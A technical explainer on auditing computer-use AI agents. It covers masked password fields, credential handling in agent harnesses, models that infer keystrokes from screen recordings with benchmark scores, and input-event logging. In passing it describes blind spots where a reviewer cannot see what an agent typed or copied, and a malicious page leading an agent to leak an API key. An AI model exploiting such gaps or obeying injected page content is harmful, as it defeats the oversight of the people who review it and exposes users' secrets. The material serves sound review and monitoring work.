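An exit code of zero can also hide a failure. *Script foundations* gives the example of a backup script that prints "backup failed" when it can't create the archive. The script has no explicit exit code, so it returns the status of its last command, which is zero because the message printed successfully. Software that checks only exit codes would miss the failure, though a reviewer who reads the logged output would notice it.

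Even an accurate exit code of zero reveals little about what happened to the files. `mv` returns zero whether it moved a draft into an empty folder or overwrote the only copy of an older one. The tool's log covers only the commands run through that tool. If the agent can also use the desktop, it may run other commands in a terminal window, and the reviewer has to look for those in the frames and any keystroke record the harness kept.

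## Passwords and other masked text

Programs mask passwords on the screen, and often PINs, card security codes and API keys (long strings that one program uses to identify itself to another), so a reviewer who has only the frames may not learn enough about what the agent typed. A shell tool's log contains the full text of each command, so if a command includes a password, anyone who can read the log may learn it.

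### Dots in web and desktop fields

A web developer creates a password field by setting an input's type to "password". The browser then draws a dot in place of each character. The page's scripts can still read the characters, and the browser sends them when the agent submits the form.

Suppose an agent types the password "maple-7-river" into a supplier's login page. The next frame shows 13 dots, one for each character. The number of visible dots may not match the password's length if the text is too wide for the field or if the field already contained something. Some programs also show a fixed number of dots for a saved password, whatever its length.

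A masked field would show the same dots for "maple-7-rover" as for 13 characters from a confidential document, but a successful login normally shows that the password was right. A failed login is harder to interpret, because the agent may have mistyped the password, its stored copy may be out of date, or the website may have locked the account.

When the agent sets a new password, nothing on the screen confirms that it typed the intended one. The usual second field only checks that the two entries match, so the agent could choose a password that nobody else knows. OpenAI tells developers to have the user take over for the final step of a password change.

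Masking also depends on the developer choosing the right kind of field. A bug report on WordPress's tracker describes a settings page that left an AI provider's API key readable. The reporter suggested a password field, perhaps with a button to show or hide the key. If an agent presses such a button to check its typing, the next frame contains the secret.

Desktop and phone apps can use the operating system's secure text fields. These normally show dots too, but many Android phones briefly display the latest character before hiding it. A screenshot would catch at most one character, but a continuous recording could capture the whole password, one character at a time. On macOS, an app can also stop other programs from observing keystrokes while a secure field has keyboard focus. A separate keystroke recorder may then miss the password, but the harness's list of action calls will still contain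 it, because the harness had the text before typing it.

Some operating systems let an app keep an entire window out of captures. If an Android app marks its window as secure, a screenshot fails or shows a blank area. Windows has one setting that blanks a window's contents in captures and another that omits the window, so the frame shows whatever is behind it. A reviewer can see from a blank rectangle that something is missing, but may not notice an omitted window because the frame can look like an ordinary desktop.

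### Prompts without echo

Terminal prompts usually hide the length as well. `sudo`, a command that runs other commands with administrator rights, traditionally turns echo off before asking for a password. Linuxiac's *sudo-rs Changes Default Password Prompt Behavior* explains that this keeps onlookers from learning the password's length, though they can still tell that someone is typing. A reviewer with only screenshots can't tell even that, because the prompt looks the same whether the agent has typed nothing or 13 characters.

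Starting with Ubuntu 26.04, the system's `sudo` command prints an asterisk for each password character typed, according to Ubuntu's *Sudo-rs enables pwfeedback by default for Resolute Raccoon*. The command is now sudo-rs, a rewrite in the Rust programming language that Ubuntu adopted in version 25.10. The older `sudo` program still shows nothing (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026).

A password prompt without asterisks on Ubuntu 26.04 doesn't prove that the agent typed nothing. An administrator can turn the asterisks off, and OMG! Ubuntu reports that anyone can hide them for one password by pressing Tab, even partway through typing it. The prompt then shows "(no-echo)". The prompt's wording can help a reviewer work out which program was running. According to Ubuntu, the older sudo program's prompt in Ubuntu 25.10 begins "[sudo] password for", and the sudo-rs prompt begins "[sudo: authenticate]".

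Ubuntu's developers considered whether the asterisks would help an attacker. They calculated that 95 printable characters allow about 4.4 × 10³¹ passwords of exactly 16 characters and about 4.7 × 10²⁹ of 15 or fewer. Knowing that a password has exactly 16 characters therefore rules out only about 1% of the possible passwords of up to 16 characters.

The ratio is about the same for a six-character password, because each extra character multiplies the possibilities by 95. An attacker gains more from learning that a password is short enough to be worth guessing. The asterisks are also terminal output, so asciinema and `script` now record the length of a `sudo` password by default.

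Silent prompts can also expose passwords. Ubuntu's security notice *USN-7867-1* describes a flaw in sudo-rs that could output a partly typed password if the prompt timed out while asterisks were turned off.

### The password in the log

Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model sensitive data such as login details. If the model has to log in, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt, inside tags such as `<robot_credentials>`. The tags label the password but don't hide it, so a harness that keeps the conversation may store several copies:

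1. The prompt contains "maple-7-river".
2. The model returns an action call to type "maple-7-river".
3. In Anthropic's sample code, the harness's result for this call is "typed: " followed by the text, which makes a third copy.
4. The sample loop sends the whole conversation back to the model at each later step, including all three copies.

A developer can easily avoid the third copy by returning only "OK", but the other two remain as long as the model itself supplies the password.

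Currents, a company that sells software-testing tools, lists traces, screenshots, logs and recordings of network traffic as places where secrets such as passwords can end up. It considers saved files riskier than a running program's memory, which disappears when the program exits. If a developer adds a file containing a password to a code repository, anyone with access to the repository can find the password by searching its history.

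Some recording features rely on users to keep secrets out of recordings. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Record & Replay, which turns a workflow that a person demonstrates on a Mac into a reusable skill for its Codex app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes tell users to avoid including secrets or sensitive data when they record.

### Why typing counts before submission

Removing a password from the log does not undo its transmission to a website. OpenAI's guidance for developers includes the rule "Typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmission." Its definition of sensitive data includes passwords, one-time codes, API keys, contact details and medical information.

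This rule affects when the agent has to ask for permission. OpenAI generally wants an agent to do as much safe work as it can and ask just before the risky step. For an ordinary form, the agent can fill in the fields and ask before submitting them. If the data is sensitive, it must ask before typing, and state what it will share, who will receive it and why. The user can approve some actions in advance, such as logging in to a site they asked the agent to visit.

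The rule makes sense because a page's scripts can read each character as it is typed and send it to a server immediately. Suppose an agent types a password into a fake login page, notices the odd web address and clears the field. The next frame shows an empty form that the agent never submitted, but the page's owner may already have the password.

The timing of a confirmation matters most when the model returns several calls in a batch, such as a click, a typing call and Enter. A confirmation just before Enter comes too late, because the text has already been typed. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to run that check before each call in the batch.

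### What session replay got wrong

Website owners have faced the same problem with session-replay scripts, which record visitors' mouse movements and typing so that the owner can play back a visit. For *No boundaries* (2017), Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan of Princeton University examined scripts from seven companies. The scripts tried to leave out passwords by skipping password fields, but some login forms designed for phones used an ordinary text field so that visitors could read what they typed, and the scripts recorded those passwords. On at least one website, a password typed into a registration form reached the replay company even if the visitor never submitted the form.

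rrweb, an open-source library for recording web pages, shows how much a recorder can choose to leave out. By default, it replaces each character in a password field with an asterisk, which preserves the length. Its `maskAllInputs` option extends this to other inputs, and `maskInputFn` lets a developer supply a different mask, such as the same five asterisks for every password. A developer can also mark a field so that rrweb ignores anything typed into it, or block an element so that the replay shows only an empty box of the same size. Someone watching that box couldn't tell whether the visitor typed anything.

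Rules based on field type fail when a developer builds the page in an unexpected way. But an agent's harness often has the password in advance, so it can keep the password from the model and search its own output for that exact text.

### Placeholders

A placeholder lets the model enter a secret by name. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, a guide to an older version of an open-source browser agent, describes the process. The developer stores the real password under a name such as `x_pass`, then tells the model to log in with the password `x_pass`. The model's action call contains only that name, and the harness puts the real password into the field.

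In a tool like this, a failed substitution can be hard to detect. If the tool types the letters "x_pass" into the field, the login fails. But if the tool also replaces real passwords with placeholders in its output, a query of the field returns "x_pass" whether the field contains the placeholder or the real password. In that case, the frame can be more useful than the log. Six dots would suggest that the agent typed the placeholder, and 13 that it typed "maple-7-river" or something of the same length.

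The current version of Browser Use avoids this by giving the model a separate command, `type_secret`. If the model tries to type one of the old tagged placeholders, the software returns an error and types nothing. A developer can also tie a secret to a web domain. Browser Use then checks the address of the page or embedded page about to receive the keystrokes, and doesn't type the secret if it can't determine the address.

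This offers some protection against fake websites, but it wouldn't stop the agent from typing the password into the real site's search box, where it would be readable in the next frame. Browser Use doesn't redact screenshots, and anyone watching its live view of a cloud browser can see what the agent types. In text, it replaces secrets with their names, even if they appear reversed or in common encodings such as base64. It redacts values shorter than four characters only where they stand alone, since "123" could be part of many harmless numbers.

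Playwright MCP, which lets AI models control a browser, has a similar option. The developer keeps the secrets in a file, and the software substitutes the real value when the model types a placeholder. It also removes any text that matches a secret from the responses the model receives. Playwright's *Configuration* page describes the option as "a convenience, not a security boundary."

Both tools have redacted secrets in some outputs but missed them in others. Aikido, a security company, reports that Browser Use versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 could pass the real values of secrets from action results to the model. According to *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*, a post on the vendor Bug0's blog, Playwright MCP didn't filter a web page's console messages until version 0.0.77.

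Anchor Browser, another vendor, offers placeholders for computer-use agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and promises that it never logs the values. With any of these tools, a reviewer may know which secret the agent used but not its value at the time. If someone later changes the password stored as `x_pass`, the old log entry refers to a value that is no longer stored.

### Password managers

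A password manager can take over the whole login. 1Password describes this arrangement for Anthropic's Claude:

1. Claude asks 1Password for a login.
2. 1Password shows the user which one, and the user approves it, chooses another or refuses.
3. 1Password fills in the login through its browser extension. Claude stops reading and tracking the page in the meantime.
4. By the time Claude looks at the page again, 1Password has already submitted the login.

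Claude learns which login 1Password used, but not the password or any one-time code. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* adds that 1Password checks afterwards whether the page has exposed any secrets. 1Password offers a similar service with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that credentials do not appear in Browserbase's logs.

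The password comes straight from storage, so a typing mistake is unlikely, although the stored copy may be out of date. Claude's own screen captures can't show the filled-in form or the moment of submission. If the website also asked whether to trust the device, a reviewer might not be able to tell what the answer was.

### Handing control to the user

The user can also type the password. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn, paused at a login and asked the user to take over the browser. The agent captured no screenshots while the user was in control, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page.

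The gap in the frames hid more than the password, because the user could do anything in the browser during the takeover. Suppose the user logs in to a shop, changes the delivery address and returns control, and the agent then places an order. The frames show the old address before the gap and the new one after it. A reviewer who doesn't know about the takeover could easily blame the agent for the change. A log of when the takeover began and ended would show that the user had control, but not what the user did.

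ChatGPT's newer cloud browser has a separate sign-in form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser, and that the model can't see them. The user doesn't need to control the whole browser to log in, so fewer unrelated actions can go missing from the record. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the browser saves cookies instead of the password, so the user may stay logged in and the records of later tasks may contain no login.

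| Method | What the log can still contain | What a reviewer may be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The password itself | Who else has read it |
| Placeholder | The secret's name, the time and perhaps the field | What the secret was at the time |
| Password manager | The login used and the time | What happened on the page during filling |
| User takeover | When it began and ended | What the user did in between |

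### How much to log

The best reason to log every keystroke is that an agent may type something it shouldn't. A malicious web page could cause it to copy a customer's API key into a masked field. The frames would show only dots, and a log that hid all text in masked fields wouldn't show the key either. Full text also makes ordinary mistakes easier to find. Block, a payments company, provides a separate command, `web_fillSecret`, for values that its software must not log. It recommends the normal typing command for everything else, because recordings are more useful when the values are visible.

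The case for redaction is that any developer, reviewer or outside company with access to a complete log could steal the passwords in it and use them. That risk lasts until someone changes the password, whereas a one-time code usually expires within minutes.

A compromise is to log the field, the number of characters and a reference to the stored secret. For the supplier's website, an entry might read "password field, 13 characters, supplier-login version 3". A reviewer can use the version number to check whether the stored password has changed since then.

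| What happened | Field, length and reference | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used another account's password | Identifies the other login | Identifies it if the reviewer knows the passwords |
| The tool typed "x_pass" literally | Shows 6 characters where there should be 13 | Shows the mistake |
| The field lost one character | Shows 13 characters, while the frame shows 12 dots | Shows all 13, while the frame shows 12 dots |
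| The agent typed a customer's API key | Shows the length but has no reference | Shows the key |
| The agent invented a new password | Shows the length but has no reference | Shows the password |

The short entry works well for the first three cases if the harness counts the characters it actually sends. Even a full log would miss the lost character, because it records what the harness sent and not what the field received. The agent doesn't have to invent a password if a password manager creates and stores one before the agent uses it.

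The API key is harder to check, but a harness could add a fingerprint to the log, a short code calculated from the typed text. If the customer's key produces the same fingerprint, the agent almost certainly typed that key. An ordinary fingerprint is unsafe for short secrets, because someone with the log could calculate the fingerprints of all one million six-digit codes and look for a match. A keyed fingerprint, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this as long as the harness keeps that secret key away from the log.

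Even then, a reviewer has to suspect a particular text before checking for it, and only the full text would reveal something nobody thought of. A harness could encrypt the full text separately, require two people to approve any access to it and delete it after a few weeks. Routine reviewers would then see only the short entry, but an investigator could still recover what the agent typed into a masked field.

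## How well keystrokes can be inferred from images alone

Most screen recordings, including software tutorials on YouTube, come without a keystroke log. To train computer-use agents on such videos, researchers have built models that infer the missing actions from the images. Their results suggest how much a reviewer could recover from an agent's screen captures when neither the harness nor a separate recorder logged the keystrokes. The models recover typed text fairly well but key commands much less reliably.

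### Inverse dynamics

Robotics researchers call this kind of inference inverse dynamics. A forward model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An inverse dynamics model takes the states on either side and predicts the action between them. Pillai and colleagues write the version for desktop frames as

*f*(*I*⁻, *I*⁺) → (*a*, *θ*)

Here *I*⁻ and *I*⁺ are the frames before and after the action, *a* is the type of action, and *θ* is its content, such as the text typed or the keys pressed. If a search box is empty in the first frame and contains "pictures of cats" in the second, the model should return the type "text entry" and the content "pictures of cats".

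OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of Minecraft play with known actions, used it to label a large collection of Minecraft videos, and trained an agent to play the game using the labelled videos. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company's account of its own computer-use model, describes Video PreTraining as the first project to apply this method at scale.

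Images alone cannot identify a keystroke that changes nothing visible. Two identical frames are consistent with Ctrl+S, Ctrl+C or no keystroke at all, so a function that infers a single answer from them will be wrong in the other cases.

A trained model settles such ties by frequency. Bayes' rule shows why:

*P*(*a* | *I*⁻, *I*⁺) ∝ *P*(*I*⁺ | *I*⁻, *a*) × *P*(*a* | *I*⁻)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the action would produce the second frame. The second is how often people take that action when the screen looks like the first frame. If Delete and Ctrl+X both remove a chart from a slide and leave identical pictures, the first factor is the same for both, and only the second can separate them. If people in the training data pressed Delete nine times as often, the model's best policy would be to answer "Delete" every time. It would be right 90% of the time on similar data,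 but wrong whenever someone pressed Ctrl+X. A reviewer looking for unusual behaviour by an agent would therefore be given the usual action even when the agent had taken the unusual one.

### Eight models on Desktop-Delta Bench

To build Desktop-Delta Bench, Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA recorded people doing office tasks in about 15 applications on Ubuntu Linux. Their recorder captured the screen 10 times a second and logged the mouse and keyboard input, which served as the correct answers. For each action, they took the last frame before a one-second window and the first frame after it. They treated keystrokes within a second of each other as one action.

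The finished test has 1,550 pairs of frames: 1,098 clicks, 172 drags, 135 text entries, 112 key commands and 33 scrolls. A model receives both frames, without a description of the task, and must choose one of the five action types and fill in the content. Typed text must match exactly, including capitals and spaces. For a key command, the model must list every key in the right order.

In July 2026 they ran eight models, each at two settings for reasoning effort or output length. They scored the choice of type with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of a model's answers of one type that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of the real actions of that type that the model finds):

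F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table shows each model's results in the setting where its average F1 across the five types was higher. The first four models are commercial, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest are open.

| Model | F1, click | F1, text entry | F1, key command | Exact text | Exact keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 81.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 84.4% | 37.5% |
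| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 66.7% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 74.1% | 38.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 49.6% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 52.6% | 8.0% |
| Holo3.1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 38.5% | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 43.0% | 9.8% |

The best model for text recovered 114 of 135 strings exactly (84.4%), and the best for key commands, Gemini, recovered 52 of 112 (46.4%). With so few key commands, the margin of error on Gemini's score is about nine percentage points either way, so its lead over the other commercial models is uncertain. The 38-point gap between text and key commands is much larger than that margin.

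Recognizing that someone typed is also easier than reading what they typed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest F1 for text entry but got a third of the strings wrong. Some errors of this kind may be trivial. A space at the end of a phrase, for example, does little more than move the text cursor.

More reasoning made little difference to scores on the key commands. Gemini scored 46.4% at both reasoning settings, and the two Claude models did slightly better at the lower one. Among the commercial models, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, from 33.0% to 39.3%.

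### Why 46.4% overstates what images can show

Human reviewers discarded any pair of frames that did not support a single answer, which would have excluded any save that left no visible change. Pillai and colleagues started with 2,732 candidates and kept 1,550.

Most of the remaining errors therefore come from the models. A later model could score 100% on the benchmark and still be unable to detect a save that changes no pixels.

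The discarded pairs matter when applying the score to an agent's whole session. Pillai and colleagues do not report how many of them were key commands. If reviewers discarded key commands at the same rate as everything else, the 112 that remained came from about 197, and the 52 correct answers would be about 26% of that total. A model might have guessed some of the discarded commands correctly, which would raise that figure. But reviewers probably discarded key commands more often than clicks, because key commands more often leave the screen unchanged, and this would lower it.

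The scores also benefit from retries. Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three for each pair and kept the best result. A reviewer can't do this with a real recording, because choosing the best of several answers requires knowing the correct one. If Gemini had used all four attempts on every pair, its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 14% to 46.4%. The low figure assumes that the attempts were independent and all the pairs equally hard, so that

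1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.464

and *p* is about 0.14. The high figure assumes that the model repeated its first answer every time. A model shown the same two images usually answers similarly, so the true rate is probably nearer the top of the range.

The question format also makes the task easier. The instructions state that one recorded action took place and require the model to choose its type, with no option for "nothing happened". The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a model would report a keystroke when the agent had pressed nothing. An agent may also make a batch of action calls between screenshots, so a reviewer has to work out how many actions there were as well as what they were.

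The test is stricter about exact keystrokes than a reviewer would be. If someone types a word and presses Enter within a second, the whole sequence counts as a key command under the instructions, and the model has to list every key. An answer of four Backspaces fails if the person pressed five, though few reviewers would care about the difference.

A reviewer usually also knows the agent's task, which the models were not given. Pillai and colleagues did not test whether a task description would help models infer keystrokes, but they tested its effect in a separate exercise, where models put three frames in chronological order. Sometimes one frame came from an unrelated recording. The description improved detection of unrelated frames by an average of 6.9 percentage points. When all three frames belonged together, it lowered the share of sets that models ordered correctly by 2.2 points. Without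 the description, the best model ordered 65.1% of those sets correctly.

### VideoAgentTrek

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a system specifically for this kind of inference. A detector marks when each action in a video starts and ends and what type it is. A second model then infers the action's content from the marked segment, such as the click's coordinates or the typed text.

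Lu and colleagues trained both parts on screen recordings with matching input logs from OpenCUA, an open project on computer-use agents. They trained the detector on 154 hours of video, reduced to four frames a second, and tested it on another 23 hours with 20,282 logged actions.

| Action type | Logged actions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
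| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Type | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Press | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

"Press" covers keystrokes other than typing. The training logs distinguish single keys (138,660 examples) from key combinations (2,570), but the test has no separate score for combinations, which presumably count as presses. The detector found only about 70 of the 842 presses, even though it did not have to identify the key. An answer counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the real action in time at all. Lu and colleagues attribute the weak results for keystrokes to "subtle visual evidence".

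This test is more informative about silent keys than Desktop-Delta Bench. Lu and colleagues describe no step that removed actions without a visible effect, so the detector had to find those too. It also had to find each action in a moving recording, which is harder than labelling a pair of frames known to contain one. But the detector is a fairly small model from 2025, and a newer, larger one could probably find more than 8%.

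For the second part of the system, people judged 500 predictions on YouTube tutorials that the model had not seen. They accepted 67.1% of the typing predictions and 17 of the 47 key-press predictions (36.2%). A prediction passed if the action would plausibly have caused the change on the screen, so "Delete" would pass for a vanished chart even if the person had pressed Ctrl+X.

Labels with this many errors can still be useful for training. Lu and colleagues ran the system on 39,000 tutorials and extracted about 1.5 million actions, 145,860 of them key presses. If 36.2% of those presses were plausible, as in the sample, about 93,000 were not. Training on the whole collection nonetheless helped raise an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. Training can work despite many wrong labels if enough of the others are right, but a reviewer checking whether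 an agent copied a particular file has only one label to rely on.

### Watch and Learn

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out key combinations. Its model recognizes six actions: clicking, releasing the mouse button, scrolling, typing, waiting and moving the pointer. A program generated more than 600,000 training examples by browsing live web pages, performing random actions and saving a frame before and after each one.

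On 100 test examples of each action, the model was right 97% of the time for waiting, 95% for clicks and 86% for typing, the lowest of the six actions. The typing score may overstate the model's ability, because the program typed common English words from a list of about 5,000. A model can often complete a blurred or half-hidden English word from context, but not an account number.

Song and colleagues explain that shortcuts such as Ctrl+C and Ctrl+Z rarely occur in data from web pages and so lack "corresponding visual context". They consider this a minor limitation, since most shortcuts have an equivalent menu item or toolbar button. This is reasonable for an agent learning a task, because it can use the menu instead, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know what an agent did.

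Another of their rules is to choose the shortest sequence of actions that fits the frames when several would look the same. This is sensible for training, because a model should not learn distinctions that the frames don't show, but in a review it would always favour the history with the fewest actions. In the earlier mail draft example, a reviewer following the rule would conclude that an agent that typed " Please hurry." and then deleted it had done nothing.

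A model can also report keystrokes that never happened. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes a model that takes ten frames, captured at five a second, and returns a list of actions that can include shortcuts such as "Cmd+S". p(doom) reports an F1 of 0.86 across all types of action on 44 Mac recordings that people had checked, but warns that the model can miss or "hallucinate" actions that leave no visual evidence, and can confuse Cmd with Ctrl. An invented "Cmd+S" may do more harm than a missed one, because a reviewer who reads it has no reason to check the file.

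### How frame selection loses typing

An hour of video at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, so most tools analyse only some of them. The usual ways of choosing frames can drop keystrokes that were visible in the original recording.

*SCREENLLM* (Jin, Petrangeli and colleagues, 2025) selects frames by how abruptly the picture changes. It measures the difference between each frame and the next, then how much that difference varies, and keeps the frames with the largest variation. This works well for a menu or a new window, which alters a large area at once. Jin and colleagues note that typing causes "minimal changes". Steady typing also alters about the same small number of pixels from one frame to the next, so the variation stays low. If an agent opens a menu, closes it and types a new payment amount, the selected frames might show the menu twice and the typing not at all. The amount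 would still be readable in a later frame if it stayed on the screen, but a reviewer could not tell when it had changed.

A fixed threshold has a similar effect. Song and colleagues tried to keep actions that had done nothing out of their training set by discarding any pair of frames that differed by fewer than 50 pixels, unless the action was a wait. This rule also removes small, meaningful changes. The dot that marks an unsaved file may be only six pixels across, so its disappearance would change at most 36 pixels, and a model trained on such data would never learn what that change means.

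Sampling at regular intervals avoids favouring large changes, but it can miss brief ones. Yan, Head and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Mentor*, compared intervals for a program that watches people use Excel. At one frame every ten seconds, the program often missed pop-up messages and quick double-clicks. At one every second, it counted the same action several times and took nearly 41 minutes to process an hour of video. They settled on five seconds, which is long enough for an agent to type a value, save the file and close it.

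### The case for working from video

Yan and colleagues chose video because it works with any application that appears on the screen. Programs that rely on logs or an application's internal interface need access that many commercial applications don't provide. Video is also the only option for existing recordings and for remote computers on which the reviewer can't install anything.

Their program identified 14 common spreadsheet actions, such as inserting a row or editing a formula, with over 90% accuracy from video of 25 recorded sessions. It did not have to identify which keys or buttons the person had used. A reviewer checking whether an agent changed a formula often doesn't need that information either, so video can be enough for this kind of question.

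A reviewer can also look beyond the frames immediately before and after an action. A keystroke may change only the hidden application state *h* or the files *p*, but a later action can make that change visible. Standard Intelligence built its labelling model around this idea. The company gives the example of Cmd+C, the Mac's copy shortcut, which nobody can label until the copied text appears somewhere else.

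The model therefore labels a stretch of video as a whole instead of moving forward one frame at a time:

1. It receives all the frames, with a blank after each one for the action.
2. It estimates how likely each possible action is for every blank.
3. It fills in the blanks about which it is most confident, for example a "K" key where the letter K has just appeared.
4. It repeats the estimate with those answers in place, until no blanks remain.

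Suppose an agent selects an account number on a web page and switches to an email draft, where the whole number appears between one frame and the next. This suggests a paste, which implies an earlier copy, probably made while the number was highlighted on the web page. With enough frames per second, a reviewer can distinguish pasting from typing, which normally adds one character at a time. A reviewer with one screenshot per action has less evidence, because typed text also appears all at once if the harness captures the screen only after the last character.

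Later frames can also help show whether the agent saved a file. If the agent closes the editor and no warning about unsaved changes appears, the file probably matched the document by then. If the agent reopens the file, its contents show which version was saved.

Standard Intelligence trained the labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings with known actions and applied it to 11 million hours of video. The company claims "high confidence" in the inferred actions for almost any video, but publishes no accuracy figure for shortcuts. Agents trained on the inferred labels did better at mouse tasks than agents trained on the smaller set with known actions, but they improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

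### What later frames cannot settle

Later frames help only if the hidden change eventually affects something on the screen. An agent may copy a number and never paste it, or paste it into a masked field, where the reviewer would see only dots. If it saves a file twice, opening the file afterwards shows only the second version.

Even when text appears to have been pasted, the images may not show how it was inserted. The agent could have used Ctrl+V or a menu, and some programs insert stored text without using the clipboard. The time of the copy is also uncertain, because the source text may have stayed highlighted for several minutes. Many reviews don't need these details, but the timing matters when a reviewer has to establish whether the agent copied a customer's details before or after the user told it to stop.

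The clipboard usually holds only the most recent item, so a second copy can remove the evidence of the first. If an agent copies an account number by mistake and then copies a harmless sentence before it pastes, only the sentence appears in the document. Later frames don't show that the number was ever on the clipboard, but another program may have read it while it was there.

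## What an input-event log adds to the images

An input-event log is a time-ordered record of action calls or input events, kept by a harness or a separate recorder. If an agent copies an account number and never pastes it, the frames don't show the copy, but the Ctrl+C can still appear in the log. A reviewer can then check the log instead of guessing from two identical frames whether the agent pressed a key.

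When the frames before and after a logged action look the same, it can be unclear whether the action worked. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoCUA, a collection of about 10,000 tasks that people carried out in 87 desktop applications, with continuous video and a log of their mouse and keyboard input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then commented on each logged action. In one recording, a person moves the pointer to the ellipse tool in Krita, a painting program. The frames before and after look the same, and the model wrote that this "suggests the action may not have been executed properly". The next entry in the log is a click at almost the same point, which selected the tool. If a person presses Ctrl+S and nothing changes on screen, the log may contain no later action that resolves the doubt.

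### Four places to record a keystroke

A keystroke passes through several programs on its way to an application, and a developer can record it at any of them.

| Where | What the record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's action call | What the model asked for, and in what order | Whether the harness did it, and any keys the harness added |
| The harness's command | The keys or text it sent, when, and any error | Which window or field received them |
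| The operating system's input events | Each key-down and key-up, including the user's own | Text that a program inserted without keys |
| Events in a web page or application | The field that received the input, and often its new content | Anything outside that page or application |

An action call can differ from the command sent to the computer. OpenAI suggests that developers translate key names such as CTRL, META and ARROWLEFT if their software uses other names. If the translation is wrong, the computer receives a different key from the one in the action-call log.

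The sample harness in Google's guide to computer use with Gemini models has a larger gap of this kind. It has no code for `hotkey` or `press_key`, the two actions a Gemini model would normally use for a key command. If the model issues a Ctrl+S command, the harness prints a warning for the developer, presses nothing and returns a result without an error. Google presumably expects developers to add the missing actions, but a reviewer can't tell from the action calls whether they did.

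Playwright, the browser-control software in Google's sample, sends keystrokes straight to the browser through a debugging connection. An operating-system recorder on the same computer may therefore log none of them, even though operating-system events come closest to what a physical keyboard would produce. The recorder will log the keys of a person using the computer at the same time, so a key that appears in its log but not among the harness's commands probably didn't come from the agent.

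A script inside a web page can record which field received each key. But it can only record keys pressed while the page has focus, and browsers commonly reserve a few shortcuts, such as Ctrl+T for a new tab.

### How an action call describes a keystroke

Anthropic's current format is `computer_toolset_20260801`, a set of 17 actions in which `type` and `key` are separate. Apart from an identifier, a request for Ctrl+S looks like this:

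```json
{"type": "tool_use", "name": "key",
 "toolset_name": "computer", "input": {"text": "ctrl+s"}}
```

The harness can answer with this:

```json
{"type": "tool_result", "toolset_name": "computer",
 "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "OK"}]}
```

The identifier links the two. Neither contains a timestamp, so the harness has to add one for a reviewer to match the keystroke to a frame.

The `text` field in a request holds the characters to type in a `type` call, the keys to press in a `key` call, and the keys to hold down in a click. Someone who searches a log for "shift" therefore has to check the action name for each match to know whether the agent typed the word or held the key.

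OpenAI and Google also separate text from key commands.

| Input | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text "1250" | `type` | `type` | `type`, with an option to press Enter |
| Ctrl+S | `key` | `keypress` | `hotkey` |
| Ctrl+click | `left_click` with "ctrl" | `click` with a list of keys | `key_down`, `click`, `key_up` |

A reviewer can't always interpret a log line on its own, as Google's last entry shows. If the model holds Ctrl with `key_down` and then presses `s` with `press_key`, the computer receives Ctrl+S, but the second line contains only an "s".

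Gemini 3 models also attach an `intent` to each action, a short statement of its purpose. In Google's example, the intent for a click is "Click the search box to type the destination." These statements can save a reviewer a lot of work, but the model writes them before the harness carries out the action, so they are not evidence of what the action did.

The recorder for the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a collection of computer sessions for accessibility research, adds a similar label to people's shortcuts. For example, it stores "Ctrl+C" with "copy", and it has labels for paste, save and opening a new tab. If the label depends only on the keys, it will be wrong wherever a program uses those keys for something else. In a terminal, Ctrl+S would be labelled "save" even though it pauses the output.

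### Several keystrokes, one frame

OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per call, so the harness captured a frame after every keystroke. The current tool batches actions in an `actions[]` array, which saves time but leaves fewer frames to compare with the log.

Suppose a batch contains a click, some typed text, Tab, Enter and Ctrl+S, and the next frame shows an unexpected dialog. From an action-call log, a reviewer can identify the five actions, but not which one opened the dialog or whether the later ones went into it.

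The log should include results as well as calls, because the harness may not have run the whole batch. Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first failure and to answer each remaining call with the text "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." A log of only the calls would include keystrokes that the harness never sent. Google's sample instead records the error and continues with the remaining calls. If a click on a search box raises an error, a harness that follows Anthropic's rule won't type the query, but Google's sample will type it into whatever has keyboard focus.

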